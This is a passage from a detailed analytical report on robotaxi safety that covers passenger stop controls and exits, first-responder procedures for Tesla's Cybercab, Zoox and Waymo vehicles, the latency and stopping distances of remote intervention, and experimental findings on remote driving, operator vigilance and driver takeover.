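On a 25 mph city street, the objections seem fairly weak compared with the benefit of a control that might work when the ADS does not. Taxis routinely stop in the lane to let people out, and drivers behind them expect it. On a freeway, the objections are much stronger. Tesla's lever already stops the car in the lane at lower speeds and perhaps pulls it over at higher ones, but the passenger has to open a door to use it. A button that triggered the same in-lane stop at city speeds, through electronics separate from the main driving computer, would be safer than the lever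 and harder for a software fault to disable.

### Getting out

A passenger who has stopped the car may still have trouble getting out. The Cybercab's doors swing outwards and upwards with electric help. If the car has lost power, the passenger has to pull the lever fully up and push the door open by hand. The door is heavy and will not stay up by itself. If the window is fully closed, the glass may shatter, so Tesla advises people to turn their heads away before they pull the lever. After a collision that has damaged one of the front wings, passengers should use the door on the other side if they can.

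When a Zoox detects a collision, it stops, alerts the company's staff, applies the parking brake, unlocks the doors and shows a "Door Open" screen, according to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025). It may not detect a light graze. If a crash disables the main battery, low-voltage batteries run the doors, cabin camera and audio link for up to about five minutes. A passenger still inside after that may have to call for help on their own phone.

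The emergency handle works with or without power. The passenger pulls it up to a right angle to release the latch, and the doors try to open automatically if they still have power. If they don't, the passenger must hold the handle up while opening the right-hand door by hand, which could be difficult with an injured arm. A flashing red light marks the handle after a crash.

Someone outside can also open the doors by breaking the small window beside them and pulling the same handle. A remote employee can play a recorded message that says, "Break the glass, then pull the handle and door at the same time." This is one of the few provisions an untrained bystander could use.

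Staying in the car can be safer than getting out. If a Cybercab stops in a freeway lane, the passenger has to weigh the risk of sitting in a stationary car against the risk of walking across traffic. Tesla's guide tells passengers to wait for a complete stop before getting out unless they are in immediate danger, but it has no advice on where to go afterwards.

### Rovebot operation

Zoox's crews can drive a vehicle that has no driving controls. In a letter, NHTSA allowed remote driving only for recovering or repositioning a vehicle and for other short jobs in the field. Zoox calls this "Rovebot operation". The letter also required Zoox to have crews available at all times to go to any vehicle, with a means of taking control this way and moving it somewhere safe. Together, these conditions suggest that a crew member can drive the vehicle while standing beside or near it.

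Further details are hard to establish because the public copy of the letter has gaps where Zoox claimed confidentiality, including one right after the sentence on remote driving. The published text does not describe the controller, give a top speed or set a deadline for the crew to arrive. In heavy traffic, the crew's journey could easily take longer than moving the vehicle.

It is unclear whether Zoox also drives its vehicles from further away. In a recall report to NHTSA, Zoox (2026) wrote that on 20 June 2026 an empty vehicle came upon an active fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked sharply and stopped. Quartz (2026) wrote that an employee then "took remote control" and backed the vehicle out, which would be remote driving. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that the employee instructed it to reverse, which would be remote assistance.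 The second account fits better with Zoox's letter to Markey, which says its tacticians only assess a scene or suggest a path.

Rovebot operation can't move a vehicle that has lost its drive power. If any airbag goes off, the Zoox disconnects its main battery within five seconds, and crews must then tow it. They can't release the parking brake on site, so they slide small wheeled platforms called skates under all four tyres and winch the 2,650 kg vehicle onto a flatbed truck.

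The Cybercab and Waymo's Jaguar both cut their high-voltage power when an airbag deploys, so a steering wheel would not help much after that. The converted car's steering wheel is more useful in the more common case, when nothing has broken but the automated driving system will not move the car.

### Police and firefighters

Police can stop a moving robotaxi by driving behind it with lights flashing. Waymo designed its cars to pull over in response and stay put until the traffic stop ends. The Cybercab does the same when it detects lights and sirens, according to Tesla's instructions quoted by The Autopian, though it may take some time to find a safe place on a highway.

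A stopped robotaxi may start moving again, and an electric car makes little noise to warn anyone. Emergency crews have to make sure it won't move before they reach inside or crawl underneath. The companies' guides describe quite different ways to do this.

| Task | Cybercab | Zoox | Waymo Jaguar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it from driving off | Call Tesla, surround the car, chock the wheels, then open a door and block it open | Call Zoox to switch off autonomous mode, check that the status lights are not green, then chock the wheels | Open any door and keep it open; chock the wheels |
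| Reach the passengers | Press the button on the door post, or reach through the window for the inside handle | Press the door button, or break the small side window and pull the emergency handle | Ask Waymo to unlock the doors, or break a window |
| Cut the power | Cut a cable loop under the bonnet or behind the passenger-side door post | No method for emergency crews | Cut two cables under the bonnet and turn a key under the rear seat |
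| Move it | Push it a short way with Tesla's help, or tow it with all four wheels off the ground | Tow it on a flatbed; use push bumpers if no Zoox crew can help | Drive it once Waymo authorises manual mode, or use a flatbed |

Waymo's Jaguar is the easiest to secure without the company's help. It cannot drive itself with a door open, and firefighters who cannot wait for Waymo to unlock a door can break a window. The bonnet release is inside, beside the steering wheel, so the crew can open the bonnet and cut the low-voltage cables.

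With a Cybercab, the crew should first phone Tesla or speak through the microphones on the door posts. Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet*, a condensed version of the emergency guide, also lists this step first. Next, they should "cage" the car by blocking it in front, behind and at the sides with something its cameras can see. If nobody answers, they should do this before touching the car. They can then open a door to stop autonomous driving, but Tesla still wants them to wait for an employee's confirmation before doing much else.

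Cutting the Cybercab's power can be awkward for emergency crews. The main cable loop they need to cut is under the bonnet. While the car has low-voltage power, they have to ask Tesla to open the bonnet remotely, and if that fails, Tesla sends a team. If that power is out, they can release the latch with an external 48-volt supply, but not a 12-volt or 16-volt one. They can instead cut a second loop behind the passenger-side door post, which they can reach by breaking through the outer panels or cutting the interior trim. Firefighters who can't wait for Tesla will probably need to know about the second loop beforehand.

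Emergency crews can do the least on their own with a Zoox vehicle. Only Zoox's remote staff or its own crew at the scene can switch off autonomous mode, although the vehicle does so automatically after it detects a collision. Firefighters cannot disconnect the main battery or the low-voltage supply, which also powers any undeployed airbags. The vehicle's status lights are green when autonomous mode is on, and purple, orange or unlit when it is off.

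Police officers trying to clear a junction are probably the people who most often need a stalled robotaxi moved. They may push a Cybercab a very short distance if it has low-voltage power and there is little risk of fire. First they have to call Tesla, and they must be in uniform and ready to show a badge to the camera on the door post. If the car rolls faster than 5 mph, it applies the parking brake. The identity check makes it harder for a thief or prankster to move the car, but it also prevents a bus driver stuck behind a Cybercab from pushing it aside.

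Waymo and Zoox both allow rougher methods of moving a car when help is unavailable. In an emergency, police may use any appropriate means to get Waymo's Jaguar off the road, though Waymo acknowledges that this will probably damage the sensors. Zoox permits the use of push bumpers, which carries the same risk.

All of this depends on the crew knowing the procedure for that vehicle. According to the web page for Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol*, the company has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person, at over 150 agencies. Zoox has also held training sessions. Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*, drawing on the Washington Post, describes one in Las Vegas for 20 firefighters, police officers and others. They learned that pulling the vehicle is better than pushing it. When they asked whether they could shut it off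 manually, they were told that they could not yet, but that Zoox was working on it.

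## The time a human response takes

A remote employee can stop a moving robotaxi only if the danger lasts longer than the employee takes to respond. The response has six steps: someone or something detects the danger, pictures of it reach the employee, the employee works out what is happening, the employee decides what to do, the command reaches the car, and the car brakes. During the first five steps, the car keeps the same speed unless the automated driving system (ADS) slows it.

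### Before the brakes come on

Road designers have long needed a figure for the human part of this delay, because drivers coming over a crest must be able to see far enough ahead to stop. The National Academies' *Key Components of Sight Distance* divides a driver's "perception-reaction time" into seeing the obstacle, working out what it means and how to respond, and starting the manoeuvre, for instance by moving a foot to the brake. FHWA, the federal highway agency, assumes this takes 2.5 seconds in total.

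A remote employee must also wait for the pictures to arrive and for the car to respond. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both delays on a research car in Luxembourg. They put a small light in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the remote driver's screen, and found that the picture took about 200 milliseconds to appear. Using motion sensors on both steering wheels, they found that the car's wheel began to turn about 300 milliseconds after the one at the remote driver's desk.

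The mobile network accounted for only about 25 of those 500 milliseconds. The team estimated that the camera took 120 and the steering controller and mechanism took 270. Switching from 4G to 5G saved less than 20 milliseconds overall, so a better camera or a faster actuator would probably help more than a better phone signal.

The research car was stationary in a car park during these tests, and brakes may respond faster or slower than steering. But other measurements of the picture delay are similar. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), an earlier test with the same vehicle, reported an average of 202 milliseconds, and *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reported mostly 150 to 160 milliseconds. Waymo's 150 milliseconds each way would make a round trip of 0.3 seconds, though the company described this as transmission time and may not have counted the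 camera or the brakes. Half a second seems a fair allowance for the whole loop.

### How far the car travels

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the rate of braking. The first term gives the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second gives the distance it covers while braking. If the speed doubles, the first term doubles and the second quadruples.

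The calculation below compares three cases:

- **The ADS brakes by itself, after 0.35 seconds.** UNECE, the United Nations commission behind many countries' vehicle rules, uses this delay to define which cut-in collisions an automated lane-keeping system must avoid.
- **An attentive remote person brakes, after 3 seconds.** This person is already watching the right car and has a command that makes it brake. The total consists of 2.5 seconds for the person and 0.5 seconds for latency.
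- **An agent answers a request, after 10 seconds.** Waymo has said only that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, so the 10 seconds are an assumption. They include latency.

In every case the car brakes on a level, dry road at 6 metres per second squared, which is also UNECE's figure. It travels at a constant speed until the brakes come on, and the calculation leaves out any vehicles behind it.

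At 45 mph, a car travels 20.1 metres per second. If the ADS brakes by itself, the car covers 20.1 × 0.35 = 7 metres before braking and 20.1² ÷ 12 = 34 metres while braking, or 41 metres in all. The other results are calculated the same way, and some totals are a metre out because of rounding.

| Distance covered | 25 mph | 45 mph | 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| While braking, in all cases | 10 m | 34 m | 70 m |
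| Before braking: ADS by itself | 4 m | 7 m | 10 m |
| Before braking: attentive remote person | 34 m | 60 m | 87 m |
| Before braking: agent answering a request | 112 m | 201 m | 291 m |
| **Total: ADS by itself** | 14 m | 41 m | 81 m |
| **Total: attentive remote person** | 44 m | 94 m | 158 m |
| **Total: agent answering a request** | 122 m | 235 m | 361 m |

At all three speeds, the ADS stops the car before it reaches the point where the remote person's command would take effect. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph, the ADS stops the car with six metres to spare. A car relying on the remote person would hit the child at 25 mph, because its brakes would not come on until it was 14 metres past the child's position.

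Different assumed values would change the total distances but not their order. TxDOT's *Sight Distance*, part of the Texas transportation department's guidance for road designers, uses a much gentler braking rate of 11.2 feet (3.4 metres) per second squared, which about 90% of drivers exceed. That rate would add 8 metres to every total at 25 mph and 53 metres at 65 mph.

Someone with a finger on the stop button could also react in under 2.5 seconds. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) cites typical driver reaction times of 600 to 700 milliseconds. With a reaction time of 0.65 seconds and the same latency, the remote person would stop the car from 45 mph in 57 metres, still 16 metres more than the ADS needs. The paper also reports a delay of 277 milliseconds for the software of an automated racing car, so 0.35 seconds for an ADS is not unrealistic.

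UNECE's 0.35 seconds exclude some time the system has to recognise that another car is moving into its lane. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the car crosses into the lane. A remote person would also have to see this movement, and would see it a fifth of a second later.

These ADS figures apply only if the system recognises the danger. If it doesn't, the shortest available stop may be the one made by the human, which takes 158 or 361 metres.

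### Latency and attention

Latency takes up half a second of the attentive person's three-second response and half a second of the ten-second response by an agent answering a request. At 65 mph, the car travels about 15 metres in that half-second and 276 metres in the agent's other nine and a half seconds. Waymo's centres in the Philippines add a tenth of a second of latency in each direction, or about six metres at that speed. An agent who needs one more second to understand the picture adds 29 metres.

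Ten seconds is close to what road designers allow people who are already driving. For places with a lot going on, TxDOT uses a longer "decision sight distance", which gives a driver 9.1 seconds before braking to a stop on an urban road, because the driver may have to pick out one sign or signal from many others. An agent who has just opened the camera view may have to do the same, and also has to work out where the car is and what it was trying to do.

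In letters to Markey, Waymo said it assesses its agents partly on handling time, and Motional said it measures how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Neither company published the results, so outsiders can't tell how long the slowest responses take. Even if the average were a few seconds, some requests could wait a minute.

In many cases, the car brakes before the remote operator has understood the situation. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) draws on expert interviews to describe how a remote intervention normally unfolds. The vehicle recognises a problem and notifies the operator while manoeuvring itself to a safe state. The operator then connects, assesses the scene and usually takes over from a standstill. If the process works this way, a ten-second response from the operator delays the trip but does not increase the stopping distance.

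A driverless car requests help only if it detects a problem. Researchers who study cars with a human driver on board measure response time from the car's request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between that request and the driver's first conscious input. A robotaxi that doesn't detect that it is in a closed freeway lane makes no request, so response time can't be measured this way and someone else has to raise the alarm.

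The person who raises the alarm could easily be a passenger. If the passenger takes 10 seconds to notice the cones, another 15 to reach the support line, and 10 more to explain the problem and get the employee to act, a car going 65 mph will have travelled about a kilometre before it starts to brake. These times are guesses, but even if all of them were halved, the car would still travel about 500 metres down the lane, with latency accounting for less than 15 of those metres.

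Latency matters more to someone who is already watching. *LAVQA* (2025) modelled how a delayed picture affects the collision risk that a remote system perceives. In a merging scenario, the real risk peaked in about 0.3 seconds. In a left turn, when latency exceeded 200 milliseconds, the system detected some risk but never registered it as high before impact. A delay of a few tenths of a second can therefore use up all the warning time, although a person who needs at least another half-second to react would probably have been too late anyway.

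One way to avoid the delay is to get the human's answer before the car needs it. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) describes an approach called look-ahead assistance. A car that expects difficulty sends its current situation to a support centre, where software simulates several ways the scene might develop. Different people say what the car should do in each version, so the car has their answers by the time it arrives. This works only if the ADS predicts the difficulty, and each request needs several people who are free at the same time.

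### When many cars ask at once

So far, an agent has always been available. In a hypothetical example, a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a city and 1,000 robotaxis send requests for help at the same moment. Seventy agents are free, about as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide in February, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle.

The agents deal with 70 cars every half-minute. After seven minutes, they have helped 980 cars, and the last 20 get their answers half a minute later. The average wait for an agent is about three minutes and 20 seconds. For cars at the back of the queue, the time an agent spends on the case is a small fraction of the delay, and latency adds very little.

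The same 1,000 requests spread evenly over an hour would keep only eight or nine agents busy. A company with plenty of staff for an ordinary day can therefore have far too few when many requests arrive at once. Doubling the number of agents to 140 would cut the longest wait to three and a half minutes. The company would need 500 agents to start on every request within 30 seconds.

Real waits could be shorter, because Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an agent answers. If half the cars did so immediately, the longest wait would again be three and a half minutes. But if the cases were harder than usual and took two minutes each, the last car would wait 28 minutes. Zoox told Markey that it can transfer sessions between centres or call in more staff, which would help with a sudden rush if staff were available. Its other remedy, taking vehicles out of service, would prevent new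 requests but wouldn't answer those from cars already stopped at dark junctions.

### Which incidents leave enough time

A remote employee can't prevent or soften a collision that is less than three seconds away, because even an attentive employee's command would arrive too late. With slightly more warning, the command could reduce the force of the impact, but a complete stop takes nearly five seconds from the first sign of danger at 25 mph and nearly eight at 65 mph. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January, it had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). That takes about 0.8 seconds at the braking rate used above, so a remote employee watching the car might have seen the child appear but couldn't have done anything before the impact.

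When a vehicle has already stopped, a slow response from remote staff prolongs the blockage but doesn't make the vehicle travel any farther. Seven minutes in their queue may be tolerable on a side street but dangerous in front of a fire station. A faster data link would make little difference in either case.

Combining a remote stop command with continuous watching could help most when a hazard continues. In the earlier example of the closed lane, at 65 mph, an employee watching the car may need 10 seconds to be sure that it doesn't belong there, so the car travels 361 metres before stopping. If the company has to wait for the passenger's call, the car travels nearly 1,100 metres. The command alone would not save those 700 metres, because nobody would know to send it until the passenger called.

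Watching every car would take a lot of people. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that queues almost disappeared with 60 remote drivers for every 100 lorries, and that average waits could reach four to ten minutes with fewer. Driving remotely takes more effort than watching, but even if one employee could follow four robotaxis at once, Waymo would have needed at least 750 people on duty in February to cover its fleet of just over 3,000 vehicles. The employee following a car would still have had to be looking at the right screen when it entered the closed lane.

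## Experiments on remote driving and takeover

In remote-driving experiments, people oversteer, brake too hard, overlook warnings at the edge of the screen and lose concentration. The stopping distances in the previous section leave out these errors because they are calculated for a fixed delay followed by perfect braking. Other experiments measure how quickly people in the driver's seat can take over from automation, which helps to judge how useful a steering wheel would be in a robotaxi.

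### Steering with a delayed picture

A delay of half a second can make a remote driver oversteer. The driver turns the wheel, sees no response, and turns it a little more. When the picture catches up, the car has turned too far, so the driver steers back and may overshoot again. When the driver brakes, the delay just makes the car travel further before it slows.

The best-known experiment on this is a driving-simulator study that Stefan Neumeier and five colleagues in Ingolstadt, Germany, published in 2019. The 300-millisecond warning in the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey is based on this study, but the figure needs some explanation. Neumeier's doctoral dissertation, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (2023), reprints the whole paper.

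The 28 participants all had driving licences but had never driven remotely. They sat in a gaming seat with a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors. Each followed a winding road, drove a slalom between pylons and parked between other cars. They did this with 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds of latency added in each direction. The simulator had its own delay of about 67 milliseconds, so the total delays from turning the wheel to seeing the result were 67, 367 and 667 milliseconds.

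The longest delay clearly made driving worse. In the slalom, the typical speed fell from about 12 mph to 9 mph, the car's position in the lane varied by about a third more, and the typical participant turned the wheels as far as they would go. Participants also left the lane more often. At 367 milliseconds, they steered more sharply and drove more slowly in the slalom, but their lane-keeping was not significantly worse.

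On the winding road, people braked harder even at the middle delay. Their median deceleration rose from 1.5 to 5.8 metres per second squared, nearly the hard braking assumed in the stopping-distance table. It was 4.4 at the longest delay, perhaps because people were driving more slowly. When parking at under 3 mph, people did about equally well at every delay.

"300 milliseconds" could therefore mean the middle setting, if it is the round-trip delay, or the longest setting, if it is the delay in each direction. Most of the damage occurred at the longest setting. Neumeier advises keeping the round trip below 300 milliseconds and thinks trained operators could cope with that. Markey's staff compared the figure with the companies' one-way latencies, which makes the companies look better than they should. Waymo's American centres, at 150 milliseconds each way, are at Neumeier's limit, and its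 centres in the Philippines, at 250, are well over it. Among the companies that gave average figures, only May Mobility is below it.

This would be a serious problem if those companies' staff drove the cars, but the companies say their staff only give advice, which Neumeier didn't test.

The experiment also can't show where remote driving becomes dangerous, because it had no other moving traffic and nothing ran into the road. Participants drove in simulated sunshine and could not hurt anyone. Neumeier measured how smoothly and accurately they drove, and warned that even the middle delay might be too long with other vehicles around. Participants' median confidence that they could remotely drive a car with passengers fell from 2 to 0.5 on a five-point scale after they tried it.

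### Adding traffic and hazards

Three later simulator experiments included the kinds of event that Neumeier left out. In *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators’ performance in inter-urban conditions* (Musicant, Botzer and Shoval, 2023), participants drove behind a car that braked suddenly, and then on a highway with other traffic. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) used a city route with pedestrians, changing traffic lights and left turns across oncoming traffic. The track in *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) had roadworks, a box rolling into the road and people getting off a bus.

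| Experiment | People | Delays compared | Effect on driving | Effect on crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musicant, Botzer and Shoval | 72 | 50, 150 and 250 ms | More swerving and less steady following at 250 ms | 8% more at 150 ms, 20% more at 250 ms |
| Musicant and colleagues | 29 | 50 and 150 ms | No significant difference | None at 50 ms, three at 150 ms |
| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | 25 | About 410, 500 and 700 ms | More steering corrections at 700 ms than at 500 ms | About 2.3 times as many at 700 ms as at 500 ms |

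None of the differences in crashes is statistically significant. In the city experiment, nobody crashed in 29 drives at the shorter delay, but that result is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 10%, the same rate as three crashes in 29 drives. For the 2026 experiment, the plausible range is from about 30% fewer crashes at the longer delay to seven and a half times as many. Crashes were more frequent with more delay in all three experiments, so there is probably a real effect, but the results don't show how large it is.

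Larger experiments on remote driving would help. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* compared a roof camera's view with a driver's view and recruited 148 students. The largest earlier study it lists had 36 participants.

Musicant and colleagues concluded that people tolerate the delays of typical 4G and 5G networks. That may be true of network delay alone, but a remote driver also has to wait for the camera, the screen and the car's steering. On the Luxembourg research car described earlier, the total delay was about half a second, and the network caused very little of it. The delays of 500 to 700 milliseconds in the 2026 experiment are therefore closer to what a remote driver would face in a real car. On that experiment's track, participants had about 0.28 crashes per drive with a 500-millisecond delay and a poor picture. That rate is concerning,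 even though the track packed many hazards into a short distance and ordinary streets would produce far fewer crashes.

*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* found an even longer delay: a real car's steering could take up to 750 milliseconds to respond. The paper concluded that the system was safe only below 20 km/h (about 12 mph), slightly above Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving. At 10 mph, a car moves more than three metres in 750 milliseconds, so it could reach a kerb before the operator's correction takes effect.

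The heart-rate results in the 2026 experiment are harder to interpret. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues report that delay raised participants' heart rates, and suggest using heart signals to detect an overloaded operator before driving suffers. But their results table shows both heart rate and the time between heartbeats increasing with delay, when one should fall as the other rises. The finding on speed is easier to accept. People with a fairly good picture drove about as fast at the longest delay as in the best conditions, but they slowed down when the picture was poor.

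Besides a clearer or faster picture, another remedy for delay is a *predictive display*, which draws the car where it should be by now instead of where the delayed video shows it. Musicant and colleagues describe an earlier simulation by Brudnak in which a 500-millisecond delay cut speed by 30% and more than doubled the distance by which drivers strayed from their path. The display reduced that straying by about a third. In the Musicant team's own experiment, at 150 milliseconds, the display didn't help, and peak braking in one left-turn task was more than twice as hard as with a 50-millisecond delay and no display. They suspect this was because the prediction disappeared whenever the car stopped and came back only once the car was moving into the junction.

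Researchers disagree on whether a late picture is as harmful as a late command. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, calls delayed commands the more alarming of the two. But an earlier robot-driving experiment by Luck and colleagues, summarised by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, found that it made no difference which of the two was delayed. The same is probably true of an emergency stop, because the car starts braking 300 milliseconds late whether the picture or the brake command is delayed by that much.

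All these findings apply equally to cars without a steering wheel, because the remote driver uses a wheel at the desk. But in a Cybercab, nobody on board can grab a wheel to correct the remote driver's mistake.

### Practice

The simulator experiments probably make remote drivers look better than they are in some ways. Participants expected something to happen, drove for short periods and knew that nobody could die. But most were beginners, who may do much worse than professionals.

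*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) studied remote drivers on real streets in Las Vegas. Safety-related events were most frequent during a driver's first 200 km. The drivers braked late for traffic signs, for example, or responded impatiently to other road users. With more experience, they braked, accelerated and steered less harshly. Better training or rules may explain some of this improvement, but it suggests that a skilled operator could do better than the simulator results.

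Tesla says its operators drive only as a last resort, so they would take a long time to build up that experience. If each rescue moved a stuck car 100 metres, an operator would need 2,000 rescues to reach 200 km. Tesla could make up the distance in training, but the letter to Markey about its remote driving doesn't give outsiders enough information to judge how well its operators perform in practice.

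### What the cameras leave out

A driver in the car can feel it sway and slide, hear tyres and horns, and turn their head, while a remote operator has only what the cameras and microphones transmit. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) calls this a "physical disconnection" between operator and vehicle. It tested a view from above, assembled from camera and laser scanner data, with 18 participants and a full-size vehicle. Real-vehicle studies often have fewer participants, and some that the paper lists had only eight.

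The German aerospace centre DLR and Delft University of Technology tested whether a seat that reproduces the car's motion helps a remote driver. DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) reports no measurable advantage at low speed, for either performance or the driving experience. Companies that only want to move a stopped car a few metres may therefore not need such a seat. A remote driver at freeway speed, who has to sense a skid, might need the motion more.

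The picture itself may be inadequate in bad weather. For another part of his dissertation, Neumeier showed people short clips from Waymo's public driving data, compressed to five levels of quality, and asked whether they would trust themselves to drive remotely with that picture. He analysed the answers of 70 people who watched on a suitable screen. At least one quality level was good enough for eight of the ten scenes. The exceptions were a suburban street on a rainy night and a highway in rain at dusk or dawn, where even the best versions scored below 2 on a four-point scale where 3 meant "rather yes".

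Those answers are opinions, and the participants never had to drive. Hoffmann and colleagues measured reactions in a 2022 experiment, which Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe. People reacted significantly more slowly at the two worst levels of picture quality. At a better but still degraded level, they felt they were driving worse, although their results hadn't clearly dropped. Underestimating their driving is at least safer than overestimating it, because an operator who feels unsure can slow down. However, when Zoox's vehicle failed to detect smoke, a remote employee would also have been looking at smoke.

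An operator may miss something that is visible on the screen. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) evaluated an interface for giving vehicles commands such as "Progress Slowly". Several participants said that the live video took up so much of their attention that someone might miss a warning sign at the edge of the display. The paper suggests removing most of the items around the edge and placing the important ones on the video. It doesn't measure how many warnings people miss, but the comments fit the operators' task, since a person choosing a path around a lorry looks at the lorry.

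Warnings can also be delivered by touch. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) had people monitor simulated ground and aerial vehicles using screens, a vibrating wearable device, or both. Hazards could appear in any of eight positions around the ground vehicle. After each trial, participants reported the hazards they had noticed and rated their own awareness and workload. A vibration could tell a remote employee that something is approaching from behind, but it would only work for hazards the ADS had detected.

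These limits matter for remote advice as well as remote driving. An agent who only advises the car can still approve a bad path if they miss a child behind a parked van. The ADS would catch only some of these mistakes.

### Supervising several cars for hours

Research on people who look after several vehicles mostly tests how they handle requests for help. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), 23 participants guided automated vehicles through roadworks, sometimes with several requests at once. The participants were young, the street was nearly straight and the experiment tested only one type of situation, so the paper describes its results as a baseline for how remote operation could work in a best-case scenario.

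An agent who switches vehicles has to work out where the new one is, what it is trying to do and which of the surrounding cars matter. Musicant and colleagues point out that ordinary drivers hardly ever have to do this. The lab probably underestimates how long an agent needs for a request, because the next vehicle there is at the same roadworks, while on a real shift it could be in another city with different traffic rules.

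Watching for mistakes is a different job from answering requests, and people are bad at it for long periods. Norman Mackworth showed this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), a study that grew out of wartime work on radar operators. Participants watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to report its occasional double steps. In a two-hour session, they missed more of these after about half an hour.

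Vigilance also declines when people monitor automated cars, even though traffic is much less dull than a pointer. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people monitor a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and report hazards. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and reacted to them more slowly. They knew that hazards would come, whereas someone watching a well-functioning robotaxi might wait weeks for one. Outside the laboratory, a bored monitor can also pick up a phone, as the safety driver did in Uber's fatal 2018 test in Arizona.

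The earlier estimate of at least 750 people to watch Waymo's February fleet made no allowance for breaks or fatigue and therefore looks too low. If each watcher needed as much time on other tasks as on watching, the company would need 1,500 people on duty. May Mobility's 75-minute stretches at the desk might suit staff who answer requests, but staff who only watch would be working well past the point at which the performance of Mackworth's participants began to decline.

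Software could do part of the monitoring, for example by comparing each car's position with a list of closed lanes and alerting an employee when a car is in one. People then wouldn't have to watch cars that are driving normally. The software would still miss a closure that nobody had entered in the list.

### Taking over from the driver's seat

Most experiments on handing control back to a human concern cars in which drivers may stop watching the road for a while but must respond when the car alerts them. In *“Take Over!” How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues compared warnings given five and seven seconds before drivers in a simulator reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided more quickly but generally responded less well. Drivers can get their hands back on the wheel quickly, but they need longer to check the next lane before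 steering into it.

Zhang and colleagues, in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the warning used sound or vibration. They were much slower if they had been holding a phone or another device. Studies with longer average times also had a wider spread, so in conditions that slow the average driver, the slowest drivers may take far longer than the average.

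People who had already faced one takeover in the same experiment were also quicker the next time. Someone in a robotaxi may have taken 300 uneventful rides and had no practice, so the experimental averages are probably closer to a best case than a typical one.

These times are usually measured from a warning, so they are of little use for estimating how long a person takes to notice a mistake that the ADS has missed. In the 40-minute monitoring experiment, people who were specifically looking for hazards never reported some of them.

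None of these experiments gave a passenger a stop button, so it is uncertain how the results apply to passengers who have one. Pressing a button takes less skill than steering around an obstacle, and the passenger doesn't need to know what is in the next lane. But drivers in an experiment have been told to take responsibility for the car, which passengers have paid to avoid. Many people would wait a few seconds to see whether the car handles the situation itself. Half the seats in a Zoox also face backwards, so passengers in them may not see a hazard ahead.

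A proper test would have to surprise passengers, because asking them to press the stop button as soon as they see a hazard would mainly measure how quickly they can press it. They could take several normal rides on a closed track before the car did something plainly wrong, such as driving past a row of cones. Researchers could then record who pressed the button and how long they took. They would also need to count the presses on normal rides, since every unnecessary stop in traffic carries a risk.

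### Putting the steering wheel back

A steering wheel and pedals give a robotaxi a human backup that a Cybercab lacks, but only if someone fit to drive is in the driver's seat and watching the road. That person must also recognise the ADS's mistake without being warned and act in time, and the car must accept their input. Waymo's cars have a steering wheel, but normally nobody sits in the driver's seat.

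Even a willing passenger behind the wheel would usually take over too late to prevent an imminent collision. An average takeover takes 2.7 seconds after a warning, and a car travelling at 45 mph covers about 54 metres in that time. A passenger who looks up from a phone and grabs the wheel might also swerve into a cyclist whom the ADS was about to avoid.

The case for a steering wheel is stronger when a trained employee sits behind it, as companies arrange during testing. The employee sees the road directly, feels the car move and has no data link to wait for, so they can react sooner than anyone at a remote desk. If the car entered a closed lane, an alert safety driver could brake within seconds of seeing the cones. But people get worse at monitoring over long periods, and the two Tesla crashes under remote control described earlier happened with a safety monitor behind the wheel. Those crashes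 show that an employee with a wheel can't always prevent a crash, even at low speed, though they don't show how many crashes other monitors have prevented.

A company could keep these people in every car permanently, with short shifts and cameras to check that they keep watching, but it would then be paying for a driver in each taxi. The experiments give no reason to expect that ordinary passengers would do the same job unpaid, and some reason to expect that most would stop watching within the first few rides.

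A steering wheel is much more useful once the car has stopped. A police officer who drives a stranded Jaguar out of a junction can take half a minute to adjust the seat and look around, and nobody needs to have been monitoring the car beforehand. A remote operator driving slowly could do part of this job for a Cybercab or a Zoox, which have no wheel. In Neumeier's parking test, people did about as well with a delay of 667 milliseconds as with almost none. But they were parking between stationary cars, and an operator at a blocked junction would also have to deal with drivers squeezing past and pedestrians crossing in front.

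## Crash investigations

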